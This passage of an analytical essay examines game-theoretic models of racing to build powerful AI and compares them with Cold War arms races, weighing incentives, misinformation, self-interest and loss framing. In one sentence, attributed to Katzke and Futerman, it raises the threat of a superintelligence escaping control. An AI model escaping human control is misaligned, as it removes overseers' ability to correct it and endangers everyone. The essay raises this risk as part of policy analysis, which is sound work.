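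Both results have exceptions. The table shows that publishing everyone's ability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Five teams can also be safer than two. If ability matters five times as much as in the table, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own ability, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

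The model fits part of the AI companies' history, since founders who feared that a careless company would lead started competing ones. But the teams in the model can't abstain, renegotiate or respond to one another. It also assumes that the first powerful AI settles the contest, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt.

Researchers at RAND, the organisation where Ellsberg had worried about Soviet missiles, built a model for governments. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If the countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Both pay a cost *c* if either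 accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, which is 24 when *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost is 10, but if it is 40, each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it.

In this model, one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, so neither can prevent it by holding back. Because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, a country that expects its rival to accelerate always does best by accelerating too. The model therefore leaves out the claim that more haste would make things worse, which is half the case for restraint. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

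The countries can also choose a pace and collect smaller returns until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 10, so that accelerating alone is worth an extra 14 once AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 10%, the baseline pace is stable if it earns about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 14 more per round. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is when Amodei most wants it.

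### When shared danger changes the game

Now raise the chance of disaster in the first game from 10% to 30% and leave everything else alone.

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We abstain | 0 | −190 |
| We build | −50 | −120 |

Building alone is now worth −50, so we should abstain if the rival abstains, but we should still build if the rival builds. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each country will abstain only if it trusts the other to do the same.

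The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster passes 20%. That threshold depends on how large the prize is compared with the disaster. If winning were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 71%, so someone who expects enormous benefits from superintelligence could still be in a prisoner's dilemma at a risk that would horrify most people.

The size of our loss if the rival wins affects how much trust we need, but not the threshold. In the second table, we should abstain if the chance that the rival builds is below 42%. If that loss were 300 instead of 100, the chance would have to be below 26%. A government that builds only because it fears losing should therefore be willing to stop once it is sure that its rival has stopped, while a government that wants to dominate may not be. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Hassabis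 said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and that Amodei agreed this would be better. They were describing a trust dilemma, whereas the White House's goal of "global dominance" better fits a prisoner's dilemma.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid it. The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence could overpower any army. If so, a rival might go to war to stop the project, a system that escaped control would be as dangerous as an enemy that had won, and whoever controlled the superintelligence could overthrow their own democracy. They conclude that informed states would race only if they expected others to.

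Katzke and Futerman admit that a state can still choose to build. In their example, the United States believes that building a system carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, while abstaining carries a 20% chance that China will build one. If both outcomes would be equally bad for American survival, building is safer for the United States, though perhaps not for everyone else. They quote Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the wartime bomb project. Discussing the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, he said that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending mankind.

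They are less convincing about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so inspectors could check it without learning much else. But the companies trying to build superintelligence train general-purpose models and sell them to the public, so inspectors looking for a dangerous project would have to examine the most valuable commercial technology in either country.

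The answers also depend heavily on the scores modellers choose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get a trust dilemma after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. Their reasons are sensible, but someone who left it at 3 could reach a different conclusion.

Roussel and colleagues make the thresholds explicit. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and measure the cost of losing control against the value of a safe win. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with their lower setting for technological uncertainty, their formulas give three results:

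- If losing control would cost less than 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they can settle into either racing or pausing.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

A lead helps less than Amodei hopes. Give one state an 88% chance of winning if both take the same precautions, and it will pause on its own once losing control costs more than about 1.4 times the value of winning. The state behind won't join it until the cost reaches about 3.6, because a pausing leader gives it a chance to catch up. (A pause in this model is a slower, perfectly safe race that somebody still wins, so the results apply better to pacing than to a ban.)

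Companies that care only about profit can reach the same kind of agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose capabilities can exceed a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. The further the leading firm exceeds the threshold, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is moderate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Faster progress on safety favours pacing. Hiding new capabilities until release makes pacing harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

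This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found information dangerous. The results differ because only Fudenberg and Koh's models let firms respond to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team learns how close its rival is and cuts its precautions once. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can stop and expect its rival to see this and follow. Amodei's outside evaluators would therefore help more by confirming that companies had slowed down than by publishing how close the companies were. Quicker detection can still backfire, because a firm that is only moderately confident that its rival is rational may prefer to let the rival stop first.

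### Weighing four explanations

People who decided to build may have read their incentives correctly, been misinformed, served their own interests, or reacted to a loss frame. All four explanations predict that people will build, so to tell them apart we need to know what people did when the threat changed or when the argument no longer served their interests.

If people were responding correctly to incentives, their efforts should rise and fall with the threat. Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons is good evidence for this explanation, since his advisers expected little benefit from such an arsenal even if the Soviet Union kept one. Ukraine's rapid purchase of drones while Russian drones were attacking it is also good evidence. The two American programmes that outlasted their original threats are evidence against the explanation, though officials had other reasons to continue both.

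A rival's rush to build AI doesn't show that rushing is wise. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) illustrates this with cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. American officials who point to Chinese labs have evidence for claim 1 but none for claim 4.

A company can be visibly anxious about a rival without being biased. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two profit-maximising companies that choose when to release an AI that may be unsafe. Under some conditions, each company waits if it expects the other to wait and releases early if it expects the other to release early. They call the early release a race driven by fear of missing out, and it can happen without any psychological error. If the technology is likely enough to be unsafe, neither company releases it early.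 Google's "code red" after ChatGPT could have been a reaction of this kind.

If bad information drove a decision, there should be a wide gap between belief and fact, followed by a change of course when somebody corrects the belief. The missile gap shows the gap between belief and fact better than any other case, but the United States kept building after the correction. The Soviet leaders who read Fuchs's reports as proof of a large American hydrogen bomb programme were also misinformed. Among the AI cases, Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, reports a journalist's complaint that the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The belief could still be true, but the missing citation suggests that nobody had checked it very hard.

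**Self-interest.** People who use the argument for their own benefit can be expected to drop it when it works against their interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accuses some opponents of AI regulation of doing this. It estimates that the safety rules under discussion would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce America's advantage in computing power from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the advantage would be more than eightfold. Large chip exports could reduce it to about twofold, yet David Sacks, who warned that regulation would help China, supported the exports.

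That is suspicious but not conclusive, because chip exports fit Sacks's idea of winning. The estimate also covers only modest rules, not ones that would slow research. Rendall and colleagues conclude more narrowly from the exports that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

The best evidence of self-interest is that Sutskever and Brockman admitted it and that the Air Force's forecasts matched its budgets. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence against self-interest, because the company could have used the argument about rivals to justify keeping the business.

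None of the eight cases shows that loss framing changed a decision. Showing that would require an example of someone who chose differently after hearing the same options described as losses, while their estimates stayed the same. The split among the atomic energy commissioners comes closest, but it has other possible explanations. Hegseth's order to weigh risks "as if we were at war" could have had this effect, but nobody has published a decision that it changed.

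Bias is therefore not needed to explain most of these decisions, but it may still have contributed. It could have inflated the estimates of rivals, and the errors would then look like the result of bad information. Musk and many Cold War officials thought it safer to overestimate a rival, and people who dread a loss may demand less evidence that it is coming.

The missile gap allows a rough test of whether self-interest or the loss frame drove the high forecasts, because people with similar evidence had different stakes. The British analysts were more accurate, but they had neither an American budget to defend nor an American lead to lose, so their accuracy fits either explanation. The US Army also stood to lose the American lead, yet it forecast fewer Soviet missiles than the Air Force did. This favours self-interest, though the State Department's high forecasts don't fit that explanation.
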